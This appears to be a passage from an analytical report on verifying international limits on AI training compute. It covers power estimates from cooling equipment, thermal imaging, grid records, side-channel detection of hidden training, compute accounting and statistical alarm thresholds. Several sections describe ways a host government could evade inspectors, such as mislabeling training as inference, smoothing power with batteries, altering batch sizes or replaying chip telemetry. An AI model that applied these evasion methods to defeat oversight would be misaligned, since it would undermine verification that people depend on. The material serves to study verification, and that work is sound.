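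SemiAnalysis made a better estimate in August 2025, before the filing came out. It counted 119 chillers, estimated their cooling capacity at roughly 200 MW, and concluded that they could support roughly 110,000 GB200s. The match is impressive even though the test wasn't blind, since Elon Musk had been posting about his data centers on X.

### Errors in the power estimate

The possible factor of two comes from the cooling unit's operating conditions, such as fan speed and air temperature. *Turning down the heat from data centers* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field study in Phoenix that found air-cooled condensers blow out air 14 to 25°F (8 to 14°C) warmer than their surroundings. The heat removed is proportional to the airflow times this temperature difference. With the same airflow, a condenser at the top of the range removes almost 80% more heat than one at the bottom, but the two look the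 same in an ordinary satellite image.

Epoch AI's errors have been smaller in practice. When it could compare its model's estimates with another figure, such as a known number of chips, they were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch AI estimates that the true IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the model's result 80% of the time. However, it adjusted the model using some of the same reference data, so the error at an unfamiliar site could be larger.

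Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases, and its estimates were almost exactly right. One case was a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model uses these figures to calculate a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to nearly the same capacity.

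A building's cooling capacity can be much higher than its IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) lists 79 MW of IT power for each building, but dividing the 210.5 MW of cooling capacity by an overhead of 1.0 to 1.2 would give 175 to 210 MW, more than twice as much. Google may have installed spare towers or designed them for unusually hot days. An analyst who counted every fan correctly could still accuse an honest operator of hiding half its computers.

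Misidentifying the equipment can cause an even bigger error. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, and the model gave an implausible 1.5 gigawatts for a building of that size. The model also doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings, because their cooling systems are hard to see from above. A site that sends its heat into a river or a district heating network would need fewer fans, so the estimate would be too low.

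Other equipment at a site can help catch errors in a power estimate. Epoch AI has six estimates of facility power for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and it settled on 147 MW. Backup generators can also indicate how much power a site uses, because operators often install enough of them to carry the whole load. They are becoming a less reliable guide at the largest AI data centers, some of which have far too little backup power to carry their full load.

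By June 2026 Colossus 2 had grown, and Epoch AI could compare three figures for its IT power. The cooling equipment could support about 850 MW and the gas turbines about 900 MW. SpaceX's filing implied at least 830 MW for the servers, which Epoch AI converts to 946 MW of IT power. The highest IT power figure is only 11% above the lowest, but Epoch AI already knew the company's plans when it compared them.

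According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about a site's power consumption or the number and type of its chips. Later results suggest that they were too pessimistic about power capacity, though their objection about chips has held up better. For example, Epoch AI's early estimates of power capacity at xAI's first Memphis site ranged from 200 to 500 MW, and the published capacity was 300 MW.

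### Chip generations

The amount of computing a site gets from each megawatt can change quickly. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the Omaha site's capacity at 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power. It projects 904,000 on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028, which is 2.7 times as much computing per megawatt. Computing per megawatt varies even more from one building to the next.

| Omaha building | Start of operation | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
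|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimated) | 79 MW | 111,000 | 1,400 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 304,000 | 3,800 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 401,000 | 5,100 |

The last two rows are forecasts for Google buildings whose sites were still empty in May 2026. If the forecasts are right, the fifth building will have ten times the computing power of the first while using the same amount of electricity. At 40% utilization, it could perform 10^27 FLOP in about 72 days, enough to violate even the most permissive proposed ban.

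Computing capacity per megawatt also varies between sites owned by the same company. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) lists 276,000 H100-equivalents on 340 MW at xAI's first Memphis data center, or about 810 per megawatt. xAI's Colossus 2, which uses newer Nvidia chips, has about 1,180 per megawatt.

A host government could understate its computing capacity by declaring old chips at a site that has new ones. The electricity, cooling and heat would all be consistent with the declaration. The government could also replace the chips in an existing building, which would require deliveries but no new fans.

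Epoch AI usually doesn't know which chips are in a building, so it infers them from the owner, the opening date, and its data on who has bought which chips. It assumes that chips start working about three months after the sale. This method is reasonable for a company that buys openly, but it would not work for a secret site with smuggled chips. It also makes the number of H100-equivalents only partly independent of the chip balance. If both use the same sales data, an error in those data would affect both, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems.

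### Who controls the power data

Cooling equipment shows how much computing a site could support, which may be far more than it is doing if the halls are half empty or the chips are idle. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) estimates the power capacity of large American data centers, then calculates their consumption under several assumptions about how heavily they were loaded. An inspecting party needs measurements of electricity or heat to learn about actual use, and the host government holds most of the best ones.

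| Source | Who controls it | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility meters and grid records | Host government and its utilities | Electricity used, hour by hour | The host can withhold or alter them |
| Visible cooling, substations and turbines | Satellite operators control the images, the host the equipment | Maximum power | Installed equipment may be idle |
| Thermal satellite images | Satellite operators | Which equipment is warm | No published error in megawatts |
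| Thermal images from aircraft or drones | Whoever flies them, if the host permits it | Which turbines or cooling units are running | The host can close its airspace |
| Sensors near power lines | Inspecting party, if it can get close | Changes in the current | They need access and calibration |

Electricity meter readings would be the best evidence if an inspecting party could trust them. A utility could add a data center's consumption to that of a factory next door, or remove the data center's account. If it removed the account, it would have to lower its generation figures, attribute the electricity to other customers or report it as lost in transmission to keep the totals consistent.

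A data center's electricity use is easier to hide in statistics that cover a larger area. China uses more than 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of about 1,100 gigawatts. A 500 MW data center is less than 0.05% of that, too little to notice in the national statistics even if nobody falsified them. A province might use 30 gigawatts on average and lose 5% of it in its power lines. If the utility reported the same data center's electricity use as transmission losses, reported losses would rise to 6.7%, which an analyst with older data would notice.

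Regional and local electricity records are much more useful than national ones, but a government can stop publishing them. The date it stops is a weak clue, because governments also restrict grid data to protect power systems from attack. An inspecting party can prepare by saving copies before a treaty starts. It would then know the local load before a suspected data center opened, but would have to estimate later changes in other ways.

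Analysts can estimate a data center's power capacity from satellite images of its substations. In 2024 the Memphis utility published an annotated satellite image of two substations at xAI's first site, one with a capacity of 8 MW and another planned for 150 MW. The Federation of American Scientists compared them with a third substation in a later image and inferred that its capacity was similar to that of the 150 MW substation because the two were about the same size. The utility's announcement of an additional 150 MW supported this estimate. But the comparison depended on the utility's published capacity for a similar substation, and a host government could withhold all such figures.

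Grid records don't help if a data center generates its own electricity. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, reports that Colossus 2 had no utility power as of mid-May 2026. Its electricity came from a site across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, with an estimated 59 turbines and about 1,300 MW of generating capacity. Dividing that capacity by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives about 930 MW of IT power, close to Epoch AI's figure for June.

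Permit records would also have missed some of this equipment. In a legal notice, the environmental law group Earthjustice alleges that xAI began installing turbines at Southaven in August 2025 without the necessary air permits, and had at least 27 there, with a total capacity of 495 MW. The turbines were still visible in satellite images. A hidden site would be harder to check, but it would still need turbines and a fuel supply, and foreign turbine makers, like foreign chiller makers, would have records of the sale.

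Koopmanschap and Barten point out that generating power off the grid would defeat electricity monitoring at any scale, and that policies encouraging data centers to bring their own power could make this look normal. In the United States, where the government and companies both favor this approach, a private power plant beside a data center would attract little attention.

An inspecting party could place sensors near the site. The magnetic field around a power line grows with the current, so a sensor close to the line can register when a large load switches on. The American company Genscape used sensors like these to estimate power plants' output for energy traders. Other sensors can pick up vibrations from compressors and fans. Koopmanschap and Barten describe ground sensors as tools for confirming a suspicion rather than for searching a country. The host government also controls the land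 where inspectors would install them.

### Heat and light from above

The best-documented use of thermal images to contradict an official account also comes from Memphis. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit legal group, commissioned a flight over xAI's first site. According to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* (2025), thermal images showed 33 of the 35 gas turbines giving off heat. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) notes that the mayor of Memphis had said only 15 were in use. An ordinary photograph could have shown how many turbines there were, but not how many were running.

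Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* describes how reporters later used a thermal drone at Southaven. Gas turbines are easy to detect this way, though, because their exhaust is so hot. The images showed that the turbines were running but not how much power they produced.

Thermal satellites can also watch sites where a government bans such flights. SatVu, which operates HotSat-2, claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) that its images can show when a data center starts operating and which substation units are under load. One SatVu image covers only 16 square kilometers, so photographing all of the United States or China once would take almost 600,000 images. The service is therefore practical only for sites that the analyst has already found. Thick clouds block thermal infrared light, although the company advertises the service as working in any weather.

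SatVu's customers are investors who want to know whether a project is on schedule, and an occasional image may be enough for them. Someone checking a 90-day training run would need images throughout the run. SatVu told DataCentreNews UK that it could provide up to 20 images a day, but only with a future constellation of satellites.

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of how accurately thermal satellites can measure a data center's power. The errors are probably large, because cooling units release most of their heat into moving air or water vapor, while satellites mainly measure the temperature of solid surfaces. A large, slightly warm unit may remove more heat than a small, hot one. Thermal images should therefore be better for checking whether a cooling system is on than for estimating how much power the data center uses.

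The free thermal images from NASA and the US Geological Survey's Landsat satellites are much less detailed. Their original pixels are 100 meters on a side (*Thermal amplification by large-footprint buildings in cold-climate cities*). A 10 MW data center with a floor area of 2,000 square meters would fill only a fifth of one pixel. A poster on possible uses of NASA data in the energy sector includes a Landsat image of a data center in Atlanta (Friedland, 2025), but this work is still exploratory.

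*The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues, 2026) compared satellite measurements of surface temperature before and after thousands of data centers opened. It found average increases of about 2°C at the sites and 1°C as far as 4.5 kilometers away, and attributed the warming to the data centers' operation. The Uptime Institute, which advises the data center industry, notes that the paper only implicitly connects the temperature increase to waste heat. The study therefore may not show that satellites can detect waste heat kilometers from a data center.

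The blogger Andy Masley argues that the warming almost certainly comes from the buildings themselves, since a new roof heats up in the sun regardless of what the building contains. The arithmetic supports his doubts about waste heat. The heat from a 100 MW data center, spread over the area within a 4.5-kilometer radius (about 64 square kilometers), comes to 1.6 watts per square meter, while sunlight delivers roughly 200 watts per square meter, averaged over day and night. Most of the data centers in the study must also have been much smaller than 100 MW, because it used 8,472 locations, and the estimated number of data centers above 10 MW worldwide is at most a sixth of that.

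An analyst who used the study to estimate power from surface temperature would therefore probably be measuring heat from roofs and parking lots. A better test would compare several data centers of known power with warehouses of the same size, at night and under different loads.

Nighttime light is even less suitable. *OpenHamoye* (2026) puts the resolution of the common satellite products at about 500 meters, and *Poverty Mapping* (2026) puts that of the underlying sensor at 750 meters. These products record lamps and gas flares, but AI chips run in closed halls and need no light, so turning off the parking lot lights could change the measurement more than starting a training run. No published study seems to have tested nighttime light as a measure of data centers' power.

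### Other users with a steady load

A busy data center uses about the same amount of electricity day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. An inspecting party with access to utility records could therefore search for large, steady loads. But many other customers also have them, including smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals.

Cryptocurrency mines look especially similar to AI data centers because they are also buildings full of computers. If one secret AI data center were hidden among the 137 known mines in the United States, a randomly chosen site would have less than a 1% chance of being it. SatVu's best-known image of a computing site shows a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, that uses 700 MW, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. Heat alone would not distinguish this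 mine from a huge AI data center.

The number of ordinary data centers makes the search harder still. Pilz and Heim's 2023 estimate is 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. These are only 70% confidence ranges, and the first is likely too low because the data omit many Chinese facilities and ones that companies run for themselves. A load of 0.1 MW is so common among commercial customers that it is almost no help in identifying a data center.

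Power data are more useful when combined with a picture of the building. A warehouse with no reason to use 10 MW at night deserves a closer look, but a paper mill with the same load does not. An inspecting party could also ask for the mill's production figures, since a data center sharing its electricity connection would make the mill seem to use too much power per ton of paper.

### How large a mismatch has to be

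An analyst who relies on power evidence alone should look for a discrepancy of at least a factor of two in megawatts. Epoch AI's figure of 80% within a factor of 1.4 implies about 99% within a factor of two if the errors follow a log-normal distribution, in which an estimate is as likely to be double the true value as half of it. For cooling equipment alone, a factor of three is safer, because the Omaha building's towers can remove more than twice the heat its computers are thought to produce. Evidence that the extra equipment is running would justify returning to a factor of two.

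Too little cooling for the declared power is stronger evidence of a false declaration than too much, because an operator can leave spare chillers idle but can't run chips without removing their heat. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Colossus 2 had only about 350 MW of cooling, although Musk had claimed a capacity of 1 GW, almost three times as much. That difference is hard to explain away. However, a government that hides computing will usually declare too little power rather than too much, so inspectors are more likely to find excess cooling, which is the weaker evidence.

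A factor-of-two uncertainty could still leave a lot of computing undetected at a large site. If a government declares 100 MW of IT power and the site really has just under 200 MW, the undeclared power, nearly 100 MW, could support about 140,000 H100-equivalents at the efficiency of Omaha's newest working building. Together they could perform 10^27 FLOP in about seven months.

The inspecting party needs a wider margin if it can't confirm the type of chip. Omaha's three working buildings differ by a factor of 2.8 in computing per megawatt. Combined with the uncertainty in power, this means a discrepancy in H100-equivalents would have to be five- to sixfold to be convincing. To confirm a smaller discrepancy, the inspecting party would need to see purchase records or the chips themselves.

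## Checking what declared data centers were used for

A government can declare every site, chip and megawatt truthfully and still hide a forbidden training run by calling it something else. Suppose it declares a million H100-equivalents, and its providers list 30,000 of them, or 3%, as serving a chatbot when they are really training a new model. At 40% utilization, those chips would perform this much arithmetic in 90 days:

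30,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nine times the limit that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, but less than a tenth of the most permissive limit, 10^27 FLOP. The government could reach the higher limit within a year using 8% of its declared chips.

Import records and satellite images cannot expose a false label, and electricity use would hardly differ. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study in which servers used about 97% of their maximum power during training and about 79% during inference. At those rates, the 30,000 chips mislabeled as running inference would draw about 23% more power than expected, which would raise the total for all million chips by only 0.7%. An outside estimate that is usually right to within a factor of 1.4 could not detect so small a difference. To learn what the chips were doing, an inspecting party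 would need measurements taken much closer to them.

### The rhythm of a training run

Power measurements taken several times a second give more information about the type of work. In each step of a training run, the chips draw a lot of power while calculating and less while exchanging their results, so the power use of the whole cluster rises and falls about once a second. By contrast, inference has no weight updates, and its requests arrive at irregular times.

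*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a way to find this rhythm with a single meter for a whole facility. The rhythm speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or network links clog, so the paper uses a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research for following a drifting signal. When the operator did not disguise the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of the recordings without a large training run. When training made up only 20% of the load, it found every run. The 30,000 chips in the example might therefore be detectable at a site with 150,000 chips, but the researchers did not test smaller shares, and a government could spread the job over several sites.

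They also tried eight disguises, and only one worked well: varying the amount of data the chips processed in each step. Its strongest form hid 73% of the five-minute recordings, but a full day of monitoring still caught 87% of the runs. In a test with a small model, training this way took 93% more computing to reach the same result. With that overhead, the hidden run in the example would be equivalent to about 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP of ordinary training, still well above a limit of 10^25.

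All these detection rates come from simulated power data, and nobody appears to have published a demonstration at a real AI data center. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Hourly utility readings would average thousands of training steps together, and 20 thermal satellite images a day would be far too few. A magnetic sensor beside a power line might be fast enough, but it also needs to be tested.

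The operator could also hide the swings in power draw by putting batteries between the chips and the meter. This would not slow the training, and the operator could explain it innocently, because grid operators want data centers to smooth their load anyway. An inspecting party could respond by placing a meter between the batteries and the chips, but this requires access to the site. Even correctly detecting the swings may not prove a violation, because some large batches of inference produce similar ones and a treaty may permit smaller training runs at the same site.

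### Sensors on individual chips

Researchers have tested sensors closer to the chips on real hardware. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded it running 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. The clearest sign of training was the weight update, which moves a lot of data but needs little arithmetic, so power dips briefly. The most effective disguise was to train only a small set of added weights and run ordinary inference between updates. Adding a rule that looked for the dip caught most of these cases. The four disguises they tried slowed training by 28% to 69%.

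Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as temperature, memory use and power. This needs no extra equipment, but the operator's software delivers the readings, and a dishonest operator could replay old ones from a permitted job. The results therefore depend on chips whose readings the operator cannot forge, and no such chips exist yet.

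High accuracy can also be misleading when few of the chips are training. Rahman and Tajdari's program recognized 98.9% of the training recordings but wrongly flagged 3.1% of the others. Applied once to the million chips in the example, it would flag about 29,700 that were training and about as many that were not. Repeating the measurement would remove random errors, but the program would keep flagging a job that resembles training but isn't.

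In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current supplied to a chip doing permitted work, then used a program to flag anything that looked different, rather than teaching the program to recognize training. The program detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. The experiment used one chip and a very small model, so it does not show whether the method would work in an operating data center.

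This method depends on honest recordings of the permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches that set the alarm threshold, the program stopped detecting one of the disguised runs altogether. False alarms did not increase, so they would not have warned inspectors. Testing the program with undisguised training would not have exposed the problem either, because the program still recognized it. The inspecting party would have to control the chips while it made the recordings.

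The table compares the four experiments.

| Experiment | What the researchers measured | Result without disguise | Result with the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a whole facility | At least 96% of training runs detected | 27% of five-minute recordings detected, 87% of runs within a day |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48% to 88% detected, or at least 98% with the extra rule |
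| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in readings from nine types of Nvidia chip | 98.2% accuracy over all jobs, some of them disguised | 43% to 87% detected |
| Kimpson | Current to one H200, compared with permitted work | One false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work | At least 99.9% of five-second recordings detected |

### Accounting for all the computing time

Inspectors would have less need to recognize training if they could show that the declared jobs used all the available computing time. Baker and colleagues call this *compute accounting*. Inspectors would measure how much computing the chips did, confirm how much the declared jobs needed, and look for a difference. They could measure computing in hours of chip use or estimate the number of operations from electricity use. They could also check whether each chip's pattern of power use fits its declared job, as in Kimpson's experiment.

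Suppose an operator declares that 10,000 H100s spent 90 days on a job of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. That implies a utilization of about 30%. If similar jobs elsewhere reach 40%, about a quarter of the chip-hours are unexplained. The operator may have used them for a hidden job or may have written slow software, and an inspector can't tell which from these numbers alone.

Baker and colleagues regard this as a core unsolved problem, since utilization can range from below 1% to around 90%. Chips also often repeat a calculation because that is faster than storing and fetching the result. They therefore perform more operations than the model requires, which gives the operator another excuse for a gap.

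An operator could also exaggerate the declared jobs until they fill the available time. It might list the same job twice, submit code with calculations the chips never performed, or declare inference whose answers it could produce with less computing. Baker and colleagues suggest checking for duplicates and asking for the intermediate results of inference. They think unperformed calculations in the code would be the hardest to catch.

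Measuring electricity does not solve the problem, because the energy needed for an operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, examined how much computing an operator could hide from a perfectly accurate power meter. Their limit has the following form:

**Hidden operations ≤ (slack in the declared job's energy + slack in the idle energy) ÷ energy per hidden operation**

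The slack is the difference between the most energy an honest operator might have used and the least the chips need for the declared work. On an Nvidia A100, a 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers being multiplied. An operator could do the declared work with numbers that take less energy to multiply, let the inspectors assume numbers that take more, and use the difference to power a hidden job. The hidden job also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

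With both limits applied, a meter could miss hidden work of up to 1.16 times the chip's full 16-bit capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones. In a test, the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity without using more energy than a run with no hidden work. However, those hidden operations were low-energy filler, and a real language model's operations took about five times as much energy as the least energy-intensive ones.

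If the hidden work costs that much, and the inspectors can also re-run the declared job and observe the chips' clock speed, the limit falls to 0.059, under some further assumptions about the hardware. No deployable method of independently observing the clock exists yet. Applied to a million H100s over 90 days, 0.059 would be about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the hidden run in the example. (The researchers measured single A100s and did not work out a limit for whole facilities, so this is only an illustration.)

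### Monitoring the network

Network monitors could provide more detail than power meters. A *network tap* copies the data passing between servers or chips, which inspectors could compare with the traffic expected from the declared job. Baker and colleagues caution that tapping all the traffic between chips would require redesigning some of the surrounding hardware. Simpler taps would miss part of the traffic, and encryption could make the rest unreadable.

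In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes keeping the operator's data confidential by giving inspectors only a *hash* of each piece of data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the original. The operator would store the data, and inspectors could later pick random samples for it to bring to a secure facility, where the data would have to match the hashes before being analyzed. If a government ordered a provider to rewrite its records after inspectors had received the hashes, the altered records would no longer match.

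Hardware faults could also cause mismatches. Cankaya warns that the agreement would quickly collapse if inspectors treated every fault as a violation, but that governments would find it easier to cheat if they could blame every mismatch on a fault. The two sides would have to measure the normal error rate beforehand and agree on how to investigate mismatches.

A treaty could also make training impractical on chips meant for inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing them into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text for users but not the constant exchange of training results, so the 30,000 chips in the example couldn't work together efficiently on a single training run. The limit would be less useful under a strict treaty, since 128 H100s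 could reach 10^24 FLOP on their own in about seven and a half months. It would also be less effective if developers found ways to train with much less communication.

### Re-running a sample

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way for inspectors to check which calculations the chips had run. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. The operator would keep a detailed record of every training run, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would choose some chips at random and ask which run their snapshots came from. They would then repeat short parts of that run to see whether it produces those weights.

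If 3% of the chips took part in a hidden run, a random sample of 100 chips would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Reliable snapshots would therefore make it easy to detect a job too small to notice in the national power figures. But the operator must not be able to turn off or forge the snapshots, and Shavit notes that many chips already sold lack the necessary security features.

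Inspectors can't check a training run by repeating all of it and comparing the finished models. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two honest runs that start from different random weights produce different but equally valid models. But a few training steps are reproducible, apart from small rounding differences, if they begin from a known starting point and use the same data in the same order.

Researchers have since implemented parts of this idea. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) describe software that records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update and repeats randomly chosen updates. They tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest, training took at most 19% longer and needed at most 11% more memory.

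Liu and Sharma designed their system to let researchers check one another's results. They assume that the trainer cannot imitate or modify the protected software that signs the records. A government with skilled hackers and full control of the machines is much harder to defend against, so a treaty would need stronger protection.

In the example, the operator claims that the chips were serving a chatbot, so inspectors would also have to repeat some inference. Chatbots normally choose their words partly at random. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method that uses the same source of randomness for the original run and the repeat, so their answers should be nearly identical. The method could detect from 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) that an operator had replaced the declared model with a less precise version. An operator who had used the chips for training would have to get 90 days' worth of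 convincing answers from somewhere else.

These checks require a lot of cooperation. The host government has to let operators store their code, training data, weights and some customer conversations, and make samples available for testing. Inspectors also need suitable chips in a facility that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting party supply and operate the computers there, while the host controls what information leaves the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says shared infrastructure of this kind would be hard to achieve.

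Rerunning a declared job only confirms that the job was real. Without trustworthy snapshots from the chips, rerunning it would not reveal jobs the operator left off the list, so inspectors would still need compute accounting to look for unexplained chip time.

### What a finished model can reveal

If a developer releases a model that is much better than the declared training seems to allow, some of the training may be missing from the declaration. The disputes over the Chinese company DeepSeek show how hard it is to draw that conclusion.

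In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. DeepSeek said that this cost excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people took it for the whole cost of catching up with American developers.

Alexandr Wang, who then ran the American company Scale AI, said in January 2025 that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s, which it could not discuss because of US export controls. SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips, but thought they were a mix of H100s, H800s and the weaker H20s. In June, an unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained large numbers of H100s. Nvidia responded that its own review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

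In a *Nature* article about its R1 model that September, DeepSeek said that turning V3 into R1 had cost $294,000 and used 512 H800s. It also acknowledged using older A100s for preparatory work. In December, The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H800. Nvidia called the claim far-fetched. In February 2026, a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells. None of these accusers published records showing which chips had trained which model.

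The declared size of V3's training is at least plausible. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The main phase of training took 2.66 million chip-hours, and an H800 has the same peak speed as an H100, which implies a utilization of 34%. This is an ordinary figure. (DeepSeek did much of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic, so the true utilization was lower still.)

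This calculation shows that the declared run was possible, but not that it was the only one. If DeepSeek had 50,000 chips, the 2,048 it declared for V3 were about 4% of them. DeepSeek's figures and its critics' figures could therefore both be correct, and testing the model would not reveal what the other chips were doing.

Better algorithms make it even harder to infer how much computing was used to train a model from how well it performs. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. After two years, a developer might therefore need an eighth as much computing as before, with a range of about 1/3 to 1/28. At the eight-month rate, a model secretly trained with four times the declared computing would perform like one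 trained with the declared amount and algorithms 16 months more advanced.

Developers can also take a shortcut by training on another model's answers, a method called distillation. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. In the *Nature* article, DeepSeek denied doing so deliberately but said its training data from the web contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. If distillation contributed to V3's abilities, some of the computing behind them took place in OpenAI's data centers and would not belong in a Chinese declaration.

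A surprisingly good model is a reason to ask for the training records and re-run parts of the training, but it is weak evidence of a violation by itself. A government could also avoid this scrutiny by never releasing the model.

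## Combining the signals and calculating how much could stay hidden

How much computing a government could hide depends largely on the errors in the inspecting party's estimates. In a hypothetical example, a government declares 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, and the inspecting party has three estimates of the true stock: a chip balance with a standard error of 10%, an estimate from electricity and cooling with 15%, and a count of sites in satellite images with 25%. The example assumes that the three errors are independent.

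The standard error is the typical size of an estimate's error. For the chip balance, it is 100,000 H100-equivalents. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of estimates fall within that distance of the truth.

### False alarms and missed violations

Even if the government is honest, the chip balance will rarely come out at exactly 1,000,000, so the inspecting party has to decide how large an excess should trigger an alarm. A lower threshold leads to more false alarms about honest governments but fewer missed violations by dishonest ones.

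Nuclear inspectors face the same choice. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how a nuclear facility lists all its material and the IAEA compares the list with its inspectors' measurements. A common rule in nuclear material accounting allows 5% false alarms and 5% missed violations. On a bell curve, 5% of measurement errors are more than 1.645 standard errors above zero, so inspectors set the alarm threshold there. The hidden amount must be another 1.645 standard errors above that threshold for inspectors to detect a real violation 95% of the time.

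**Detectable quantity = (1.645 + 1.645) × standard error = 3.29 × standard error**

With the chip balance alone, the inspecting party can reliably detect about 330,000 hidden H100-equivalents. With the electricity estimate alone it can detect about 490,000, and with the site count alone about 820,000.

Averaging the three estimates gives a better result, provided that the more precise ones count for more. The best weights are proportional to one divided by the square of each standard error, which gives the chip balance 62%, electricity 28% and the site count 10%. The standard error of the average is:

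**1 ÷ √(1/10² + 1/15² + 1/25²) ≈ 7.9%**

The detectable quantity falls to about 260,000. Most of the improvement comes from the electricity estimate, since combining it with the chip balance alone would lower the quantity to about 274,000. The site count is still useful because a government that has falsified the purchase records may not have disguised the buildings.

At 40% utilization, 260,000 H100-equivalents could perform this much arithmetic in 90 days:

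260,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 8.1 × 10^26 FLOP

The hidden run, about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, would be just under the most permissive proposed limit, 10^27 FLOP. The 330,000 H100-equivalents that the chip balance alone could miss would be enough to slightly exceed that limit, so the two extra estimates make a difference there, but not for the stricter proposals. The run would be 80 times the limit of 10^25 FLOP that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose and 800 times the 10^24 FLOP in the treaty text by Scher and colleagues. That treaty text also bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train a finished model, an amount 32 H100-equivalents could reach in 90 days.

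A government that hides less than the detectable quantity still risks triggering the alarm. The table shows the chance that the combined estimate would cross the alarm line, about 130,000 H100-equivalents above the declaration.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | What they could do | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 10^25 FLOP in 90 days | 5.4% |
| 79,000 | 10^27 FLOP in a year | 26% |
| 130,000 | 10^27 FLOP in about 7 months | 50% |
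| 260,000 | 10^27 FLOP in 111 days | 95% |
| 320,000 | 10^27 FLOP in 90 days | 99% |

An honest government has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm, so the 5.4% chance in the top row is almost no protection. The estimates are useful against a government in a hurry to reach 10^27 FLOP, but much less useful against one that can wait a year.

An alarm is also much less than 95% likely to be correct when few countries are cheating. Suppose the inspecting party checks 20 such countries, and one of them is hiding 260,000 H100-equivalents. On average, it will get about one correct alarm and one false one, so each alarm has about a 50% chance of being correct. If the inspecting party allowed only a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 1% chance of missing hidden chips, the detectable quantity would rise to about 370,000 H100-equivalents.

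Nuclear accounting has the same weakness at large plants. If a plant handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year and the accounts have a standard error of 1%, the smallest detectable loss is about 260 kilograms. The IAEA treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors therefore also take measurements on site, verify the layout of facilities and keep them under surveillance, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023).

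### Errors that do not cancel

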